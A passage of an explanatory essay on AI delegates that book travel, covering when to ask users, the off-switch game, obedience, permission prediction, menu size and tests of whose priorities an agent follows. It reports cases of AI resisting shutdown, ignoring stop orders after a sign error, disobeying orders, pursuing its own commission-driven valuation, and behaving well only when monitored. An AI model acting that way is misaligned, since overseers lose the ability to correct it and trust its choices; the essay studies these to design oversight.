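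The cost of undoing a mistake also determines how sure the delegate should be before acting alone. Suppose a question costs the traveller $2 and would reveal any mistake. If a wrong booking costs $20 to change, the delegate should ask when the probability of a mistake is above 10%. If a wrong booking would waste a $2,000 ticket, it should ask when the probability is above 0.1%. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* includes one version of its tests in which the assistant's action ends the conversation and another in which the user can correct it.

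### The off-switch game

A delegate can also propose a booking and let the traveller stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a system has a reason to do this. The paper is about whether an AI system would let people switch it off. A system that is certain of its goal has a reason to stop them, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

In their game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person, but does not know *U*. It has three options:

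- It can act without giving the person a chance to intervene, which is worth *U*.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person either allows it, which is worth *U*, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the person. Its incentive to defer is the difference between proposing the action and the better of the other two options:

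incentive to defer = E[P(person allows it) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

If the person allows the action exactly when it is good for them, the incentive is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is uncertain whether *U* is positive or negative. The robot can then infer from being switched off that the action would have been bad, so it has no reason to resist. For the new flight, *U* is 3*r* − 150, and the incentive is the same $6.67 as before.

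The incentive to ask shrinks as the delegate becomes more confident. Suppose a delegate expects a flight to leave the traveller $20 better off, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve. Letting the traveller decide is worth $7.91 if the standard deviation is $40, $1.67 if it is $20, and only 8 cents if it is $10. In the last case, a small inconvenience from asking would be enough to make the delegate book without approval.

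The incentive also shrinks as the person makes more mistakes. If the traveller's approval of the $150 flight follows the logit model, the incentive depends on their choice consistency:

| Choice consistency per dollar | Incentive to propose the $150 flight |
|---|---|
| No mistakes | $6.67 |
| 0.05 | $2.43 |
| 0.02 | $0.05 |
| 0 (random answers) | −$1.88 |

The last figure is negative because the person's decision in the game is final. A delegate that only asks for advice could ignore random answers, but one that defers has to follow them.

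Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula that combines both effects when the robot's uncertainty follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

incentive to defer = *σ*² × *s* − |*μ*| × P(person overrules the robot)

Here *s* is how much the probability of approval rises, on average, for each extra unit of value. It is high when the person can tell good actions from bad ones. The second part is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. If the robot is certain of *U*, it should defer only to someone who never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends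 on only five statistics.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making a delegate very uncertain, so that it always defers, makes it less useful, even though this might seem safer. In their simulations, the robot did the most good when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, because the robot was also worse at picking one to propose.

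### False confidence

A delegate can be very confident because its model of the traveller is wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyses a robot that infers a person's weights from their orders and decides each time whether to obey. If its model is correct and the person sometimes makes mistakes, the best robot does better on average than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying.

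A delegate may wrongly override an order when its model lacks something the person cares about. Suppose a traveller orders a flight because it leaves from a nearer airport, even though another flight is faster and cheaper. If the delegate knows only about price and time, the other flight will score better whatever positive weights it gives them. It will treat the order as a mistake and book the other flight, however many such orders it receives. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed too rarely and could do worse than robots that always obeyed.

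Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than they needed to, but still learned to outperform a policy of always obeying. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. This has a drawback for a booking delegate with a short record, because each extra feature adds a weight, which takes more varied bookings to estimate.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks, for each one, whether weights fitted to that order alone would have led it to the same action. If the model is adequate, the check should nearly always pass, because a single order is easy to explain. If the check often fails, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. With a trial of ten orders, the test improved the performance of robots that lacked features and did not reduce that of robots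 with a complete model.

The test relies on fitting the weights by maximum likelihood, because a robot that averages over a posterior may reject even a reasonable first order if its prior favors a different action. Maximum likelihood also has the advantage that assuming the wrong level of consistency in the user's choices only rescales the fitted weights, so the robot's actions do not change.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, points out that a trial period can miss some faults. His example is a robot that cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts every order correctly, passes the test, and then always performs the bad action. A booking delegate could do this if its data listed both refundable and nonrefundable tickets as "economy". If the traveller ordered only refundable tickets during the trial, the delegate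 would correctly predict "economy" each time, but afterwards it might book nonrefundable tickets.

Carey also shows that the off switch can fail when it is most needed. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows which, but the robot doesn't. There is a 10% chance that a programming error has reversed a sign, so that the robot values the disaster at +54. With this error, the robot considers the risky action better in either case and ignores any order to stop. The error leads to disaster in 5% of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since the person can never gain more than 2, the robot is not worth using, whatever orders they give.

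If the robot has to obey the stop order whatever it calculates, the person can order the safe action and stop the robot if it disobeys. The outcome is worth 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. But the protection fails if the robot can avoid the point where the person could stop it. Carey concludes that the stop function should be a small, separate piece of software that engineers can verify, and that the rest of the system should have no incentive to remove it. A spending limit at the traveller's bank gives similar protection against a faulty booking delegate, because the limit doesn't depend on the delegate's estimate of what the traveller wants.

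### Predicting which permissions users would give

An agent that books a flight may need the user's passport number or card details, and few users want to approve every request. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues tested whether software could predict which requests a user would approve. They asked 205 people in the United States whether an imagined AI assistant could share particular data for tasks in eight areas, including travel and finance. A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their other decisions and from those of similar people.

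When the system decided every request, it was right 85.1% of the time. When it decided only those where its confidence was at least 0.91, it was right 94.4% of the time, but it left 74.1% of the requests undecided. For every 1,000 requests, this means:

| Rule | Questions to the user | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decide every request | 0 | 149 |
| Decide only when confident | 741 | About 15 |

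If users always answer correctly, the 741 questions prevent about 134 mistakes, or one for every 5.5 questions. The stricter rule is therefore better than deciding everything if an average mistake is more than about 5.5 times as bad for the user as being asked a question. A threshold between the two might be better still.

For comparison with the 85.1%, a system that always shared the data would have been right 69% of the time, since users allowed sharing in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions. Without any of the user's earlier decisions, the model did slightly worse, at 66.9%. Decisions from one to four earlier tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%. The model was right every time for 12.7% of users, but only 49% of the time for one person who generally shared data for travel and health and refused for shopping and finance.

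Wu and colleagues also tested the model only on requests that participants answered with "always" or "never". Participants could instead answer yes or no and ask to be consulted again next time. On average, they chose "always" for 33.8% of requests and "never" for 10.7%, so they wanted to be consulted again about more than half. The accuracy figures therefore do not show whether the model could recognise the requests that users wanted to keep deciding themselves.

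A single accuracy figure also counts all mistakes equally. If the agent wrongly withholds a card number, the user can provide it a minute later, but nobody can take back a number that has reached a dishonest website. If wrongly sharing is ten times as bad as wrongly refusing, the agent should share only when the probability that the user would agree is above 10/11, or about 91%. For a film preference, where sharing by mistake does little harm, 50% might be enough.

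Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, examines whether developers should build such costs into a predictor's training or apply them afterwards. He gives conditions under which it is best to train the predictor to give accurate probabilities and apply the costs only when making the decision. The same predictions can then serve users with different priorities, or one user whose priorities change. But if people have to apply the costs themselves and find it difficult to do so correctly, building the costs into the predictor can work better.

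### Offering a short menu

The delegate can also show the traveller a few flights and let them choose. With only two flights, this amounts to asking whether they would pay $150 to save three hours. With more flights, the delegate has to decide how many to show.

Suppose there is also a flight that saves an hour and a half for $65. At the average rate of $48.75 an hour, its expected gain over the cheapest flight is $8.13, so the delegate would book it if it had to choose alone. Letting the traveller choose between this flight and the cheapest one adds $1.13 to the expected gain. Also offering the $150 flight adds only another 37 cents, because few of the possible rates are high enough to justify it.

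If the traveller spends half a minute on each flight, each one costs about 41 cents of their time. A menu of two is therefore worth 32 cents more than booking the middle flight without asking, and the third flight is not worth showing. The menu is much less valuable than the original $6.67 question because the middle flight is a reasonable choice at most of the possible rates.

Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, analyse the length of a menu when the user can also describe what they want. In their model, products and preferences have *d* features, and a product is worth more the more closely it matches the user's preferences. The user sends an imprecise message, and the assistant recommends *n* products. The aim is to maximise

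value of the best recommendation − *λ*₁ × information in the message − *λ*₂ × log *n*

where *λ*₁ is the cost of communicating and *λ*₂ the cost of searching the menu. When describing preferences becomes more expensive, the best message becomes less precise and the best menu longer. When searching becomes more expensive, the opposite happens.

The menu must grow quickly with the number of preferences the user leaves out. If a traveller has not mentioned four yes-or-no preferences, such as whether they want a window seat, covering every combination takes 16 options. Each question the traveller answers halves this number. In the model, the best length grows roughly as e^(*αd*), where *α* depends on the two costs. Dong and colleagues give an example with *d* = 15 and *α* = 0.15 where the best menu has 15 products, but their own formula gives about 9, so the example is a poor guide to how long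 a real menu should be.

The best approach also depends on how the assistant picks its recommendations. If it draws them at random, weighted by how likely the user is to want each one, a partial description and a menu are often best. A more sophisticated assistant picks options closer to what the user described. In that case, when the options have many features, the best approach is either a precise description with one recommendation or a long menu with no description, whichever takes the user less effort.

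These results assume that the user always finds the best option on the menu, and that going from 10 options to 20 takes no more effort than going from one to two. Reading a list of flights probably takes time in proportion to its length, which favours shorter menus. The options can also influence the choice. In the compromise effect, for example, people favour the middle option. A menu adds one of the traveller's own choices to the record, but the delegate also has to record which flights it chose to show.

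## Checking whose priorities the delegate follows

A traveller who lets a delegate book trips without asking first sees only the bookings, which may not reflect what the traveller wants. These bookings are choices too, so the methods for inferring a person's priorities from their choices also work on the delegate.

Afriat's test for loops uses only the delegate's choices. Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that researchers can run such tests on a language model as often as they like, using invented shopping problems and no human feedback. In a 2023 study that Andrews cites, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 on a consistency scale with a maximum of 1, higher than people scored in similar experiments. Andrews also stresses that a perfectly consistent model can have terrible goals. For example, a delegate that always booked the flight with the highest commission would pass the test.

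### Two valuations in one record

To find out whose goals an agent follows, Suleymanov treats its choices as a mixture. In the *Luce Alignment Model*, the agent follows the principal's valuation *u* with probability *α* and its own valuation *v* the rest of the time:

P(agent takes *x*) = *α* × *u*(*x*) / Σ*u* + (1 − *α*) × *v*(*x*) / Σ*v*

The sums run over all the options on the menu. Each half of the formula is the logit model, with exp(*β* × value) written as a single positive number. The formula separates *compliance* (*α*) from *alignment* (how similar *u* and *v* are).

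Suppose a traveller values hotels A, B and C at 4, 2 and 1. The agent values them at 1, 2 and 4, perhaps because C pays its developer a commission, and the agent's compliance is 70%.

| Who chooses | Menu | A | B | C | Odds of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller | A, B, C | 57% | 29% | 14% | 2.00 |
| Agent, ignoring the traveller | A, B, C | 14% | 29% | 57% | 0.50 |
| Agent, 70% compliant | A, B | 57% | 43% | – | 1.31 |
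| Agent, 70% compliant | A, B, C | 44% | 29% | 27% | 1.55 |

The traveller's odds of A over B are 2 to 1 whether or not C is available. The agent's own valuation would also give constant odds, but a mixture of the two does not. If C is available, the agent usually books it when ignoring the traveller. A larger share of the remaining bookings of A and B therefore comes from the traveller's valuation (82%, up from 70%), and the odds rise from 1.31 to 1.55.

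Suleymanov proves that the odds stay constant across all menus only if the agent always complies, never complies, or has the same valuation as the principal. Shifting odds therefore reveal a mixture, but some pairs of options don't show the shift. In this example, the odds of A over C are 1.63 with or without B. The shift can also be hard to detect. A tester would need about 2,700 choices from each menu for an 80% chance of distinguishing odds of 1.31 from 1.55 at the usual 5% significance level. No traveller makes that many bookings, but an agent can make them in simulation.

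### Comparing the agent with the principal

If the tester also has the principal's own choices, the compliance follows from a short calculation. Let *p* stand for the agent's probabilities and *h* for the traveller's, with a subscript for the number of hotels on the menu:

own shift = *p*₃(A) × *p*₂(B) − *p*₃(B) × *p*₂(A)

cross shift = *p*₃(A) × *h*₂(B) + *h*₃(A) × *p*₂(B) − *p*₃(B) × *h*₂(A) − *h*₃(B) × *p*₂(A)

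compliance = own shift / cross shift

The own shift is zero if the agent's odds are the same on both menus. The cross shift compares the agent's odds with the traveller's in the same way. In the example, the own shift is 0.0300 and the cross shift is 0.0429, which gives a compliance of 0.7. The tester can then subtract the traveller's part from the agent's choices. The agent takes C from the full menu 27.1% of the time, and following the traveller accounts for 0.7 × 14.3% = 10 percentage points of that. The other 17.1 points come from the 30% of occasions when the agent follows its own valuation, so it must take C on 57% of those.

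If the agent's choices match the traveller's exactly, the calculation cannot show whether the agent is perfectly compliant or perfectly aligned. The difference matters if the agent later becomes less compliant. In the example, a fall in compliance from 100% to 70% would raise the share of bookings at C from 14% to 27%, but it would change nothing if the agent's valuation were the same as the traveller's.

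### When only the agent's choices are available

Without the principal's choices, no amount of data on the agent is enough to tell which valuation is the principal's and which is the agent's. For example, an agent that follows the traveller's valuation (4, 2, 1) 70% of the time and its own (1, 2, 4) otherwise makes the same choices as one that follows a traveller's valuation (1, 2, 4) 30% of the time and its own (4, 2, 1) otherwise.

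The tester can still learn how far apart the two valuations are. Suleymanov shows that choices among at least four options almost always determine both valuations, though not which is which. In one of the paper's examples, the valuations are (1, 2, 4, 5) and (1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2), with a compliance of 75%. For the second option, the equations give three candidate values: 2, 0.8 and about 1.34. The correct pair, 2 and 0.8, implies a compliance of 75% or 25%, while 2 and 1.34 would imply 59% or 41%. The fourth option allows only 75% or 25%, which rules out 2 and 1.34.

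A tester who assumes that the agent complies more than half the time can then assign the labels. Asking the principal is safer. In the same example, someone with the first valuation would choose the fourth option over the first with probability 5/6, compared with 1/6 for someone with the second valuation. If the principal chose the fourth option twice, the evidence would therefore favour the first valuation by 25 to 1.

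Suleymanov also suggests comparing an agent's compliance in the laboratory with its compliance in real use, since a sophisticated agent might behave well only when it expects to be monitored. If the principal has the same priorities in both settings, the laboratory result also shows which valuation is the principal's.

The model assumes that the principal's own odds do not depend on the menu. This can be harmless in a laboratory, where researchers can invent a principal who meets the assumption. Real people are susceptible to decoys, and a delegate that faithfully copied such a person would produce shifting odds without having any goals of its own. A delegate that faithfully served a traveller who makes different trade-offs on work trips and holidays would also produce shifting odds if the tester did not know which trips were which. The tester should therefore check whether the principal's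 own odds shift before attributing the shift to the delegate's goals.

### Misread menus

The agent may also have the right priorities but misunderstand which options the user is choosing from. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation. The agent defines economics more broadly than the user does and recommends an article from a political science journal.

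In Kops and Tsakas's model, the agent forms its own reading *I*(*S*) of each menu *S* and picks its favourite option from that reading, which may omit options or include ones that were never on the menu. The only requirement is that when a menu grows, the agent still sees every option it saw before. If it recommends B from a short menu and A from a longer one that includes all the same options, it must have considered B both times, so it prefers A to B. Kops and Tsakas prove that a stable ranking combined with misreading can explain a set of recommendations exactly when the preferences inferred this way contain no loop.

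More than one ranking may fit the agent's recommendations. If the agent never recommends hotel C, it may rank C low or may never have considered it. All its recommendations could therefore suit the traveller even though its ranking differs from theirs. The difference might appear only after an update that leads the agent to consider C.

Conversely, an agent can have the right priorities and still recommend the wrong option. Suppose the agent and the traveller both prefer A to B and B to C, but the agent mistakes A for B, B for C, and C for A. Offered A and B, it treats this as a choice between B and C, and recommends B. Offered B and C, it recommends A, which isn't available. Changing this agent's priorities would be a mistake, since they are already correct.

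If the agent mixes up the options consistently, a tester can find the error by offering one hotel at a time and seeing which one the agent names. The tester can then work out the agent's ranking from its choices on larger menus. These mathematical results assume that the agent always gives the same answer to the same menu, but language models often give different answers.

### Mistaken beliefs or misplaced priorities

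A delegate can understand the options correctly and still misjudge what will happen. For example, one that always avoids short connections may overestimate either the risk of missing a connection or how much missing it would matter to the traveller. We can't tell which from its choices alone, just as we can't from a person's bookings.

With an AI system, a tester can ask for the probability and the decision separately. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, did this for four medical tasks, such as deciding whether a patient has diabetes. Each language model estimated the probability of illness. In a separate request, it diagnosed the patient as ill, diagnosed the patient as not ill, or deferred the decision. If *p* is the reported probability of illness, the expected costs of these actions are

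diagnosing illness: (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm

diagnosing no illness: *p* × cost of a missed illness

deferring: cost of deferring

The researchers then fitted a logit model in which actions with lower expected costs are more likely. The fit gives the ratios between the three costs, just as a traveller's bookings give an exchange rate. They also asked each AI model what costs it would use. The table shows how often the AI models' decisions were the best given the costs and probabilities.

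| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when given the correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |

The fitted costs have an advantage over the reported ones because they come from the decisions they are meant to explain. Some models also deferred almost every time on certain tasks, which is easy to fit but reveals little about how they weigh errors. Even so, the reported costs were clearly a poor guide to the models' behaviour. A traveller who asks a delegate how it weighs price against time should check the answer against the bookings it makes.

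Telling the models which costs to use usually moved their fitted ratios towards the requested ones, but the ratios often stopped short or went too far, and sometimes moved the wrong way. Yamin and colleagues calculated how much each instruction would have helped if the model had fully adopted the requested costs, and the correlation with the actual improvement was 0.56. When they used the costs the model did adopt, the correlation rose to 0.91. The remaining errors therefore came mostly from models not adopting the costs they were given.

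Correcting the models' beliefs also seemed to change their priorities. When the researchers supplied the right probability, the models deferred less often, as if they now put more weight on avoiding deferral. Predictions that changed only the beliefs had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement, compared with 0.75 for predictions that also let the priorities change. A developer who gives a booking agent better data on missed connections should therefore recheck the agent's priorities.

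The method assumes that the model bases its decisions on the probabilities it reports. Yamin and colleagues found that random errors of about 10% in these probabilities changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%. But a model could still consistently report a lower risk than it acts on, which would make its priorities look more cautious than they are.

### What sways a shopping agent

When the user has not mentioned a preference, the agent's own tendencies determine the choice. In their main experiments, Cherep and colleagues measured these tendencies in 17 language models over more than 80,000 trials. Each agent looked at two product pages and put one product in the cart without being told what the user wanted. The researchers varied the order of the pages and sometimes added a label, such as "This product is a best seller!"

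The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the probability that an agent chose a product. The last row gives the averages for 30 people choosing between the same products.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +16.7 | +61.8 | +24.5 | +13.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | +46.7 | +32.5 | +37.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | +48.8 | +33.8 | +31.2 |
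| GPT-4.1 Nano | +88.8 | +2.9 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| People | +4.0 | +5.0 | +9.4 | +9.9 |

Preferring a cheaper or better-rated product is a reasonable default when the user has said nothing. Some labels are also informative. The most effective one marked the product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site, and another offered two items for the price of one. But the order in which the agent opened the pages has nothing to do with what the user wants, and GPT-4.1 Nano chose almost entirely by order.

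These tendencies became stronger when the products were otherwise similar. With equal prices and ratings, a label added 53 points for GPT-5 and 62 for GPT-4o. In the tests with equal ratings, most of these older models also favoured the product they had seen second, though GPT-5 showed no significant order effect.

The comparison with people probably exaggerates the difference. The human figures are averages over 30 individuals, and if some look for bargains while others distrust low prices, their preferences partly cancel out. An agent repeats the same tendency for every user. The effect of labels therefore matters commercially, since a seller who finds a phrase that works on one popular agent can use it to influence purchases for all of that agent's users.

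Order effects can also mislead someone testing for a mixture of valuations. If adding hotel C changes A's position on the page, the odds of A over B may shift even if the agent has no hidden preference for any hotel. The tester should therefore shuffle the options.

### What the record loses after delegation

Even a delegate that follows its principal perfectly leaves less evidence of what the principal wants. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) describes two customers whose agents book the same hotel. One customer wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting, and at current prices this hotel is best for both. The booking platform records two identical transactions, which do not show whether guests would prefer soundproofing or better transport links. Gupta is an independent author, and the study uses only synthetic data, so it does not show how often this happens.

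People who book for themselves can also choose the same hotel for different reasons. But their other choices along the way, such as which hotels they look at and which filters they use, may reveal the reason. After delegation, the record contains the agent's searches instead. A new delegate that took over both accounts could not tell which customer to move if the street outside became noisy.

The record can also become misleading if the delegate learns from its own bookings. The original traveller's two choices put the value of an hour between $37.50 and $60, and the delegate might act on the midpoint, $48.75. Suppose it turns down a faster flight that costs an extra $50 for each hour saved. If it counts this as the traveller's choice, the interval shrinks to $37.50 to $50 and the midpoint falls to $43.75. It then turns down a flight at $45 an hour and accepts one at $40. After three bookings,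 it has narrowed the value to between $40 and $45 without learning anything from the traveller, who may value an hour at $55.

Marking each booking with who made it prevents this error but does not replace the missing choices. Without them, anyone checking the delegate has to compare its bookings with what the traveller wanted before delegating. If the traveller's priorities have changed since then, a delegate that still follows the old ones will look more obedient than one that has kept up. The traveller could make every tenth booking personally, but at six flights a year that adds only one choice every 20 months, so most new evidence would have to come from asking the traveller questions.
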